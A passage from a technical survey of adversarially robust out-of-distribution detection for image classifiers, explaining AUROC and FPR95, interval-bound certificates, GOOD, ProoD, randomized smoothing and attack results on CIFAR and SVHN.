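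| Outliers accepted when all inliers pass | 4/4 | 2/4 |

Detector 1 has the higher AUROC, but it gives one inlier a very low score, and a threshold low enough to accept that inlier accepts every outlier. Detector 2 fails completely on two outliers but handles the other two well, so it is better when every inlier must be accepted. If the operator can tolerate rejecting one inlier in four, Detector 1 is better again, because it can then reject every outlier while Detector 2 still accepts two.

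Apart from ties, an FPR95 of $f$ limits the AUROC to the range

$$0.95\,(1 - f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - 0.05 f$$

The lower limit holds because the detector accepts at least 95% of inliers once the threshold is low enough to accept a share $f$ of outliers. The upper limit holds because the detector accepts less than 95% of inliers at any stricter threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 80% can therefore have any FPR95 from about 16% to 100%. Only an AUROC above 95% rules out an FPR95 of 100%, and a detector with an AUROC of 99% can still have an FPR95 of 20%.

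Such reversals also occur in published results. Stoica and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 outliers at a radius of 2/255 and compared ROSS built on softmax confidence with ROSS built on energy. The energy version had the better average AUROC, 80.57% against 77.65%, but the worse average FPR95, 59.94% against 55.87%. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, Meinke and colleagues' detector, ProoD, had an adversarial AUROC of 46.8%, against 21.7% for the ATOM they retrained. ATOM had a slightly better adversarial FPR95, 98.8% against 99.7%. This reversal has little practical meaning because both detectors accept nearly every attacked outlier at this threshold, yet ProoD would look far safer to deploy judged by AUROC alone.

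Once most detectors have an adversarial FPR95 close to 100%, FPR95 no longer shows which ones are improving, and AUROC is better for tracking progress. Someone deciding whether to deploy a detector needs the false positive rate at the threshold they intend to use. The layout of *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark that does not use worst-case attacks, would suit both purposes. For each type of anomaly, it lists the detector with the best AUROC beside the one with the best FPR95, and gives both metrics for each.

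## Proving a limit on what any search could find

A search can find an image with a high score in the ball around an outlier, but it can't rule out a higher one. A certificate can, because it is a proof that no image in the ball scores above a stated value $u$. If an attack on the same ball found a score of $\hat{s}$, then

$$\hat{s} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') \;\le\; u$$

If $u$ is at or below the detector's threshold, the detector rejects every image in the ball. If $\hat{s}$ is above the threshold, the detector accepts at least one. If the threshold lies between the two, only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can settle whether the detector accepts any image in the ball.

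### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit on the output of each unit in a network, and these limits hold for every image in the ball. An ordinary forward pass computes only one number per unit.

For pixel $i$, the limits are $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ and $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Let $W_+$ be the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by 0, and $W_-$ the same matrix with its positive entries replaced by 0. In the form that Meinke and colleagues use, the limits $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ of one layer give those of the next:

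$$\overline{z}_{\text{next}} = \text{relu}\big(W_+ \overline{z} + W_- \underline{z} + b\big), \qquad \underline{z}_{\text{next}} = \text{relu}\big(W_+ \underline{z} + W_- \overline{z} + b\big)$$

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the limits of the sum gives limits for the ReLU's output. Valid limits for one layer therefore give valid limits for the next, and so on through the network. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its limits are just those of its sums.

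The calculation takes about as much compute as a few forward passes. It has no steps or restarts, and it doesn't follow the score's gradient, so it still works where the score is flat. Bitterwolf and colleagues could therefore certify whole test sets instead of only the subsets they attacked.

The two-pixel network from earlier shows what IBP computes correctly and what information it loses. The network's score is $\text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and each pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

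| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Each unit after its ReLU | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0 | 0.4 |

The search that started at the centre found a worst case of 0. The true worst case is 0.2, and IBP proves that the score can't exceed 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, that bound proves that the detector rejects the whole square. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector still rejects it, but IBP can't prove this.

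The extra 0.2 arises because IBP bounds the two units separately, even though they share their inputs. The first unit reaches 0.2 only when $x_2 = 0.4$, and the second only when $x_2 = 0.6$. Each limit is exact, but no image reaches both. The possible pairs of outputs fill a triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. IBP replaces the triangle with the smallest square that contains it, then adds the two outputs at the corner $(0.2, 0.2)$, which is outside the triangle.

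For a single linear score, IBP gives the exact worst case, $s(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, if we ignore any clipping of pixel values. The slack appears when later layers combine units that share inputs, and it can grow quickly with depth. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 10, the intervals can become ten times wider at every layer, or 100,000 times after five.

As a result, IBP usually gives no useful bound for a network trained without it. Bitterwolf and colleagues report average upper bounds of 100.0% on the confidence around outliers for their ordinarily trained, Outlier Exposure and ACET networks. But attacks had only partly succeeded against the CIFAR-10 ACET network, which had an adversarial AUROC of 74.5% against CIFAR-100, so a bound of 100% isn't evidence that a detector is weak.

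Tighter proof methods than IBP exist, but they take more computation. Meinke and colleagues note that another group applied one to ACET networks and obtained much weaker guarantees than IBP gives for networks trained with IBP. The training method can therefore matter more than the tightness of the proof method.

### From logits to confidence

IBP gives limits on the logits, but for a confidence detector we need a limit on the largest softmax probability. The simplest approach would combine the upper limit of one logit with the lower limits of all the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues get a tighter limit by using the differences between logits.

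The probability of class $k$ can be written as

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-(f_k(x) - f_l(x))}}$$

Let $D_{kl}$ be a proven upper limit on $f_k - f_l$ throughout the ball, with $D_{kk} = 0$. Replacing each difference by its upper limit can only shrink the terms in the sum, which can only raise the probability. Therefore

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \max_k p_k(x') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}$$

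To find $D_{kl}$, the tester subtracts the last-layer weights of class $l$ from those of class $k$ and treats the result as the weights of one more unit. The subtraction cancels whatever the two logits have in common. Suppose a hidden unit $z$ ranges from 0 to 2, and the two logits are $3z + 1$ and $3z$. If the tester bounds each logit separately, the first can be as high as 7 and the second as low as 0, which gives a difference of 7 and a confidence of 99.9%. The actual difference is always 1, which gives a confidence of 73.1%.

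Even moderate limits on the differences still allow high confidence. With ten classes and the same $D$ for every pair of different classes, the confidence bound is 10% at $D = 0$, 23% at $D = 1$, 69% at $D = 3$ and 94% at $D = 5$.

The energy score is simpler to bound. It rises with every logit, so putting the upper limit of each logit into the energy formula gives a valid certificate.

### Guaranteed AUROC

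The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven bound for each outlier in place of the highest score an attack found. In the earlier example, the four inliers score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. A certificate might give the four outliers the bounds below.

| Outlier | Highest score found | Inliers above it | Proven bound | Inliers above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |
| B | 0.92 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 |
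| C | 0.97 | 1 | 0.995 | 0 |
| D | 0.995 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | | 5 |

The guaranteed AUROC is 5/16, or about 31%, and the adversarial AUROC is 7/16, or about 44%. The true worst-case AUROC lies between them. The attack and the proof give the same count for outliers A and D, so the remaining uncertainty comes only from B and C. For those two, the gap could come from a weak search, a loose proof or both.

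At the threshold just below 0.80, the attack gets B, C and D accepted, and the proof shows that no allowed change can get A accepted. The adversarial and guaranteed false positive rates are therefore both 3/4, so that rate is exact and no better attack could raise it.

When the guaranteed and adversarial AUROCs are close, both the search and the certificate must be nearly as good as possible. For the same images and radius, the guaranteed value can't exceed the adversarial one, which can't exceed the ordinary one. A published result that breaks this order contains a mistake, unless its values come from different images. The proof covers only the balls around the tested outliers, so any claim about new outliers is subject to the usual sampling error.

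A guaranteed AUROC of 0 often means only that nobody has a useful bound. Meinke and colleagues report 0 for every method without a certificate.

### GOOD: training a classifier to have small bounds

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, is the training method that produced the 22.7% bound for the chimpanzee. The steps of IBP are simple functions of the weights, so Bitterwolf and colleagues could differentiate the bound and train the network to reduce it. Their loss has two parts, the ordinary classification loss on inliers and a penalty on auxiliary outliers:

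$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\kappa}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\left(1 + \frac{D(z_j)^2}{2}\right), \qquad D(z) = \max_{k,l} D_{kl}(z)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss for an inlier $x_i$ with label $y_i$, $z_j$ is an auxiliary outlier, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty uses only the largest of the difference limits, $D$, which is enough to keep the confidence anywhere in the ball at or below $e^{D}/K$. For ten classes and $D = 1$, this bound is 27%, slightly looser than the 23% above. Both bounds are smallest when all logits are equal throughout the ball, but the looser one avoids numerical problems early in training, when the difference limits are very large.

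The logarithm stops those early values from dominating the classification loss. At $D = 1000$ the penalty is about 13, whereas $D^2/2$ would be 500,000. When $D$ is small, the penalty is close to $D^2/2$ and still pushes the limit towards zero.

Applying the full penalty from the start could still make the network give every input the same probabilities and never recover. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore started from a trained CEDA network. They increased $\varepsilon$ steadily until epoch 204 and $\kappa$ until epoch 298, then continued training to epoch 900.

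The basic version, GOOD-100, applies the worst-case penalty to every auxiliary outlier. This is a poor idea when some of the outliers are really inliers, as with the web images used for CIFAR-10. The quantile version ranks the outliers in each batch by their worst-case penalty and applies that penalty only to the lowest-ranked ones. GOOD-80, for example, applies it to the 102 outliers with the lowest values in a batch of 128. For the other 26, it computes the penalty at $\varepsilon = 0$, which penalizes high confidence only on the image itself.

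The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 inliers and CIFAR-100 outliers at a radius of 0.01.

| Network | Ordinary AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-20 | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| GOOD-40 | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD-60 | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| GOOD-80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-90 | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
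| GOOD-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

As the penalty covers more outliers, the guarantee improves but ordinary detection gets worse. The gap between the adversarial and guaranteed values also narrows, from about 21 points to half a point. Even GOOD-80's guaranteed 42.3% is far above the 11.0% that the Outlier Exposure network scored under attack, so GOOD-80 is the more robust of the two on this task, and no new attack could change that.

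That is a weak standard, though, because GOOD-80's guaranteed AUROC is no higher than the 50% a detector would get by giving every input the same score. Its average confidence on inliers was 64.1%, while its average upper bound on confidence around CIFAR-100 outliers was 64.4%. Its average confidence on the unaltered outliers was 23.1%, so it separates the two datasets well when the outliers are unaltered. GOOD-100 has a guaranteed AUROC slightly above 50%, but its AUROC on unaltered outliers is 14 points below that of a network with no defence.

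GOOD does much better when the inliers are house numbers (SVHN). At a radius of 0.03, GOOD-100 had an adversarial AUROC of 97.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues report its ordinary AUROC as 99.0% in one table and 99.6% in another. Its guaranteed AUROC was 98.1% against CIFAR-10 and 98.9% against images of classrooms.

The guarantee changes greatly when the inlier and outlier sets are swapped. GOOD-100 trained on SVHN house numbers guarantees 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images, while GOOD-100 trained on CIFAR-10 guarantees only 56.9% against SVHN, even though the perturbation radius for CIFAR-10 is a third as large. House numbers look unlike most of the web images used as auxiliary outliers, while many of those images resemble CIFAR-10 photographs.

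Even on SVHN, GOOD-100 guarantees an AUROC of only 73.5% against smooth noise, made by blurring random pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest this is because house numbers are similarly smooth. When they doubled the radius to 0.06, the intervals became wide enough for the slack in the bounds to matter again, and the guarantee against CIFAR-100 fell to 80.6% while the adversarial AUROC fell only to 91.7%.

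Handwritten letters give the least informative result. With MNIST digits as inliers and a radius of 0.3, GOOD-100 had an ordinary AUROC of 99.0% against letters, an adversarial AUROC of 53.8% and a guaranteed AUROC of 3.3%. The true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. Some letters can pass for digits, which limits what any proof could show, but much of the 50-point gap may also come from looseness in the IBP bound.

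GOOD-80 and GOOD-100 both classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore describe the loss of accuracy as small. Meinke and colleagues object that IBP needs a fairly shallow network, while standard deeper networks reach about 95%. Both are right, but the second comparison matters more to someone choosing a classifier. Meinke and colleagues also tried GOOD on CIFAR-100, where it must limit differences between 100 classes, and got an accuracy below 25%.

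A certificate is also easier to reproduce than an attack. Meinke and colleagues recomputed GOOD-80's guarantee against CIFAR-100 on 1,000 images and got 42.5%, close to the original 42.3% on the full set. The two groups' attack results on the same network differed by nearly 16 points.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

ProoD avoids the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier uncertified. Meinke and colleagues add a small second network, the discriminator, which only has to decide whether an input is an inlier. Its output $q(x)$ is the estimated probability that it is. If $c_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, the combined probability is

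$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, c_y(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

The class probabilities come entirely from the classifier if the discriminator gives the input probability 1 of being an inlier, and they are all $1/K$ if it gives probability 0. Mixing in an equal share for each class doesn't change which class ranks first, so adding a discriminator to an existing classifier leaves its accuracy unchanged.

The certificate follows from the fact that $c_y(x)$ can't exceed 1, whatever an attacker does to the classifier:

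$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} p(y \mid x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{x' \in B(x)} q(x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

IBP only has to bound the discriminator. If it proves that $q$ stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, then with ten classes the final confidence can't exceed 28%.

The discriminator computes a single number $g(x)$ and sets $q(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{-g(x_i)}\big) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\big(1 + e^{\overline{g}(z_j)}\big)$$

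where $\overline{g}(z_j)$ is the IBP upper limit over the ball around outlier $z_j$. The first part raises $g$ on unaltered inliers, and the second lowers its worst case around outliers. One limit replaces all the differences between classes that GOOD must control, which makes training more stable and allows many classes. The discriminator has five layers with weights and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network.

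Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with Outlier Exposure on the combined output. The classifier already gives ordinary outliers low confidence. If an attacker alters an outlier to make the classifier confident, the discriminator still caps the confidence of the combined output.

The cap has a drawback, because a discriminator trained only for worst-case outliers does poorly at the ordinary task. Used alone on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it had an ordinary AUROC of 62.9% and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1%. To give the classifier more influence, Meinke and colleagues added a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ after training the discriminator. The training loss treats inliers and outliers as equally common, but with ten inlier classes they used $\Delta = 3$, which corresponds to assuming about 95% of inputs are inliers.

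To see the drawback of the shift, suppose an inlier has $q = 0.9$ and a classifier confidence of 0.80, and IBP proves that $q$ is at most 0.2 around an outlier.

| | Without the shift | With $\Delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ for the inlier | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bound on $q$ around the outlier | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Final confidence for the inlier | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Bound on confidence around the outlier | 0.28 | 0.85 |

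Without the shift, the proof guarantees that the inlier ranks above every altered version of the outlier, but the shift removes this guarantee for the pair. Meinke and colleagues evaluated seven values of $\Delta$ on auxiliary outliers. Among the values that beat Outlier Exposure in the ordinary test, they chose the one with the best guarantee. If none beat it, they chose the one with the best ordinary AUROC. They didn't learn $\Delta$ during training, because a large value helps the classifier's confidence on inliers, so training would have favored one and removed the guarantee.

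The results at a radius of 0.01 were as follows.

| Inliers | Accuracy | Outliers | Ordinary AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16% | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.25% | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

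ProoD's accuracies are all within 0.2 points of those for Outlier Exposure, so it largely solves the accuracy problem, but it doesn't solve the robustness problem. The adversarial and guaranteed values differ by less than a point in every row, so the true worst-case AUROC of the CIFAR-100 network against CIFAR-10 images is about 17%.

A developer who can't retrain a deployed classifier can attach a separately trained discriminator to it. For the Restricted ImageNet classifier, this gave a guaranteed AUROC of 50.1% against flowers, while training the classifier on the combined output gave 57.5%. The CIFAR-10 network still had a guaranteed AUROC of 39.2% against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius.

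At a practical threshold, however, ProoD guarantees almost nothing. Its guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 was 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 100% for the other outlier sets in the main comparison. Attacks raised the measured rate almost as high, so the weak guarantee isn't just due to a loose proof. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can prove a useful limit on this rate.

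GOOD-100 for SVHN is an exception they overlook. As shown earlier, a detector with an FPR95 of $f$ has an AUROC of at most $1 - 0.05f$, and the same bound applies when both values are guaranteed. A guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 therefore limits the FPR95 to about 54%, and 98.9% against classrooms limits it to about 22%. These limits are high for a safety device, but they hold against every attack within the ball.

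### Certificates for other kinds of distance

CCU, the method that models the density of the training data, also comes with a proof, but for a different kind of ball. It fits two mixtures of Gaussians, one to inliers and one to outliers. Where the inlier density is small compared with the outlier density, CCU spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes. If the ratio of the two densities is at most $b$ throughout some region, the confidence there is at most

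$$\frac{1 + Kb}{K(1 + b)}$$

With ten classes, that is 10% when $b$ is 0, 55% when $b$ is 1 and 92% when $b$ is 10.

CCU's theory limits $b$ within a given Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. To use the result for an l-infinity ball, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to find a Mahalanobis ball large enough to contain the cube. A corner of the cube is at an l2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. If the smallest standard deviation in any direction is $\sigma_{\min}$, a safe Mahalanobis radius is

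$$R = \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{d}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues print the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in their version, but their distance divides by the spread, so the smallest eigenvalue sets the limit. For small colour images, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the data vary little in some directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.02$, for example, the radius is about 28 standard deviations, and a ball that large reaches places where the inlier density dominates.

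In practice, the bounds were too loose to be useful even around uniform noise, where they exceeded the highest confidence on any test inlier. CCU's guaranteed AUROC on noise was therefore 0%, although its AUROC under attack was still 100%. Bitterwolf and colleagues rightly attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of ball.

Randomized smoothing has a similar difficulty. It replaces a classifier $F$ with its average output over many noisy copies of the input:

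$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to $x$ leaves most of the noisy copies looking much as they would have anyway, so $G$ can't change abruptly, however erratic $F$ is. Its slope is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ in any direction. If $p$ is the largest class probability under $G$ at the original image, then within an l2 distance $r$ the confidence is at most

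$$p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{r}{\sigma}$$

Smoothing works for any architecture, with no special training. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses it to certify existing detectors and acknowledges two limitations. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier $G$, not to the original classifier $F$. It also holds only with high probability, because the average can't be computed exactly. The paper estimates it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error.

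Franco and colleagues let $r$ depend on the image instead of fixing it. When $p$ is above 1/2, they set $r = \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The bound on confidence then becomes $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. At $p = 60\%$ and their noise level of $\sigma = 0.12$, the radius is 0.03 and the bound is 80%. Once $p$ is above about 66%, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the confidence.

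The slope limit holds for $G$ everywhere, so a fixed radius would have given a valid bound for images with $p$ of 1/2 or less. Franco and colleagues instead give all these images a score of 0, because they hold that the limit doesn't apply there. For an outlier, a score of 0 is the best possible result for the detector, even if a slight change to the image would raise the confidence. They also replace the inliers' scores with upper bounds. Their l2 "guaranteed AUC" is therefore not a lower limit on the worst-case AUROC as defined here, and they rightly warn against comparing it directly with the l-infinity value.

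A valid l2 certificate would still be of little use for the l-infinity ball. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the corners are at an l2 distance of about 0.55. With $\sigma = 0.12$, the slope limit allows the confidence to rise by 3.7 over that distance, but confidence cannot rise by more than 1 anyway. Limiting the rise to 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9, which would obscure the image.

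Franco and colleagues suggest handling the mismatch by requiring a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. But with 10,000 noisy copies and their error rate, the highest $p$ anyone could establish is about 99.93%. That limits the certified radius to 0.38, so no image could meet the requirement.

Their own detector, DISTRO, gets its l-infinity guarantee from ProoD. It places a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes this kind of denoised smoothing as adding Gaussian noise to the image, removing it with the diffusion model, and classifying the result. The denoiser helps because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images.

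DISTRO's average guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity ball was 59.53%, nearly the same as ProoD's 59.56%. This is expected from the mixing formula, because the certificate allows for the classifier's confidence reaching 1, so a more robust classifier can't improve the bound around an outlier. DISTRO's adversarial AUROC was much higher, at 83.24% against 64.22%. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed and adversarial values, a range of almost 24 points for DISTRO and less than 5 for ProoD. DISTRO's adversarial AUROC may be higher because the denoiser protects the classifier, or because the denoiser's random noise makes the search fail.

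In the same paper, Franco and colleagues compare retrained networks and list ATOM with an adversarial AUROC of 62.79% and a guaranteed AUROC of 97.63% for the same l-infinity radius. A guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within that radius, so it can't be higher than the adversarial AUROC, and at least one of the figures is wrong. The 97.63% is probably the wrong one, because ATOM's training provides no certificate and their main table gives its l-infinity guarantee as 0.

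### Newer detectors

ROSS, the 2026 detector based on 25 noisy copies of an image, resembles a smoothing method, but Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance for it. The median part of its score could in principle be certified. If an attacker moves an image by an l2 distance $r$, the new median can't exceed the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the scores for noisy copies of the original image, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. At the smallest radius in the paper's attacks, 2/255, $r$ can reach 0.43 for small colour images. With the paper's usual noise level of 0.1, the bound is then a quantile above 99.999%. Estimating it would take hundreds of thousands of copies, and it would be close to the highest score that noise can produce. A certificate would also have to cover the part of ROSS that rewards stable scores.

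Other recent guarantees cover different quantities. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from unlabelled inputs after deployment, so undetected outliers can contaminate what they learn. Its detector, WARDEN, has certified limits on this contamination and on how often it wrongly flags inliers.

In a stress test, an attacker moved every outlier part of the way towards its nearest inlier in feature space. The certificates held at every strength of attack, and the average false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. But WARDEN's detection rate for outliers fell from 61.5% with no movement to 0.4% when the attacker moved them three quarters of the way. Some of those outliers may have become hard for any detector to tell from inliers, because the attack wasn't confined to a small ball that would keep them recognisable. Even so, a limit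 on false alarms can hold while a detector misses nearly every outlier, so it can't replace a limit on the scores of altered outliers.

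## How detectors without a defence score

The low adversarial AUROCs of undefended detectors are firm evidence that these detectors fail, because a stronger search for worst-case outliers can only lower the values further. The exact values depend on the search.

### Seven detectors on CIFAR-10

Stoica and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements. They attached several detectors to a pre-trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and raised the outliers' scores with 40 steps of PGD. They averaged the results over three training runs and OpenOOD's six near and far outlier sets for CIFAR-10.

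GEN scores an input by the generalised entropy of its class probabilities. fDBD estimates how far the input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, assuming that outliers lie closer to them. ODIN rescales the logits and shifts the input slightly to raise its softmax confidence before scoring it. PRO applies another detector's score to points near the input and uses the lowest value it finds. It appears twice because it is paired with two different scores.

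| Detector | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 8/255 | FPR95 at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 92.6% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| PRO with GEN | 73.0% | 41.3% | 10.5% | 79.2% |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% | 61.8% |

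At 4/255 every detector has an AUROC below the 50% that random scores would give, and at 8/255 each accepts at least 99.5% of the attacked outliers at the usual threshold. The table has no column for unattacked outliers because Stoica and colleagues don't report those results for these detectors. GEN's AUROC without an attack is probably around 90%, since ROSS built on GEN with very weak noise had 91.2%.

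Softmax confidence, energy and GEN stay within three points of one another at every radius, so the choice among them hardly matters here. fDBD and PRO do better, but that is weak evidence for choosing them in deployment. According to the paper, the attack followed the gradient of the base score. If that means it ignored the search PRO runs on each input, an attack that included the search might do more damage.

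The ranking may also depend on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one architecture and found that no detector was best for all of them. The study used ordinary outliers, but there is no obvious reason why rankings under attack would be more stable.

### Raising outliers and lowering inliers

PRO and ODIN both perturb an input before scoring it, PRO to lower the score and ODIN to raise it. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that small perturbations change the scores of inliers less than those of outliers. PRO therefore takes the lowest nearby score, which should lower the scores of outliers more. ODIN relies on the scores of inliers rising more than those of outliers.

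Stoica and colleagues argue that each method resists the attack that moves scores in the same direction as the method does. They say PRO, which searches for lower scores, helps when an attacker lowers the scores of inliers, and ODIN, which steps towards higher scores, helps when an attacker raises the scores of outliers. The next table gives both methods' AUROCs under each attack at 4/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, inliers lowered | CIFAR-10, outliers raised | CIFAR-100, inliers lowered | CIFAR-100, outliers raised |
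|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| GEN | 52.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| PRO with GEN | 71.9% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 28.4% |

The paper's text swaps ODIN's two results on CIFAR-100. It gives 31.36% when the attack lowers inliers' scores and 27.76% when it raises outliers' scores, while the table has these figures the other way round. Only the table's version fits the explanation. But ODIN's results on CIFAR-10 contradict the explanation, because ODIN does worse against raised outliers at all three radii.

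Comparing each method with the score it builds on tests the explanation better than comparing the two attacks on one detector, because even detectors that don't move the input can be weaker against raised outliers. On CIFAR-10, this is true of softmax confidence, energy, GEN and fDBD at every radius. Adding PRO to fDBD on CIFAR-100 gains 5.9 points against lowered inliers and loses 2.0 against raised outliers, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, PRO improves on fDBD against both attacks, but gains much more against lowered inliers.

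A linear approximation suggests where the asymmetry comes from. Let $G_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of the absolute slopes of the score at an inlier and $G_{\text{out}}$ the same sum at an outlier. If PRO searches within radius $r$, it lowers the two scores by $rG_{\text{in}}$ and $rG_{\text{out}}$, which leaves a gap of

$$s_{\text{in}} - s_{\text{out}} + r\,(G_{\text{out}} - G_{\text{in}})$$

An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ reduces this gap by $\varepsilon G_{\text{out}}$ if it raises the outlier's score and by $\varepsilon G_{\text{in}}$ if it lowers the inlier's. If outliers have steeper scores, raising them reduces the gap more, with or without PRO. PRO's contribution, $r(G_{\text{out}} - G_{\text{in}})$, is the same in both cases, so as long as the score is linear, PRO shouldn't help more against one attack than the other.

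Real scores are nonlinear, which could explain the difference. A strong attack may move an outlier into a region where the score is high and nearly flat, so PRO's short search can't lower it much. When the attacker lowers inlier scores instead, the outliers are unchanged and PRO still lowers their scores. This would matter more at large radii, and the CIFAR-10 results for GEN fit that pattern. At 2/255, adding PRO gains 16.1 points against raised outliers and 9.8 against lowered inliers. At 8/255, the gains are 7.0 and 30.0.

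*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Images altered to maximise CLIP's classification error became "falsely stable". This supports the idea only indirectly, because the paper studied classification rather than outlier detection. Measuring the slopes at attacked outliers would test the idea directly.

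### Good ordinary detection as protection

Outlier Exposure was among the best methods in the ordinary test in 2020, so attacking it gave an early indication of whether doing well in that test brings any robustness. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked both it and an ordinarily trained network, using the 500-step Auto-PGD search and the transferred images described earlier. Each cell below gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

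| Inliers and radius | Outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | House numbers | 87.7% → 10.6% | 97.6% → 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 84.3% → 13.0% | 92.4% → 11.0% |
| House numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 94.9% → 11.3% | 100.0% → 60.2% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Clothing | 98.0% → 34.2% | 99.9% → 76.8% |

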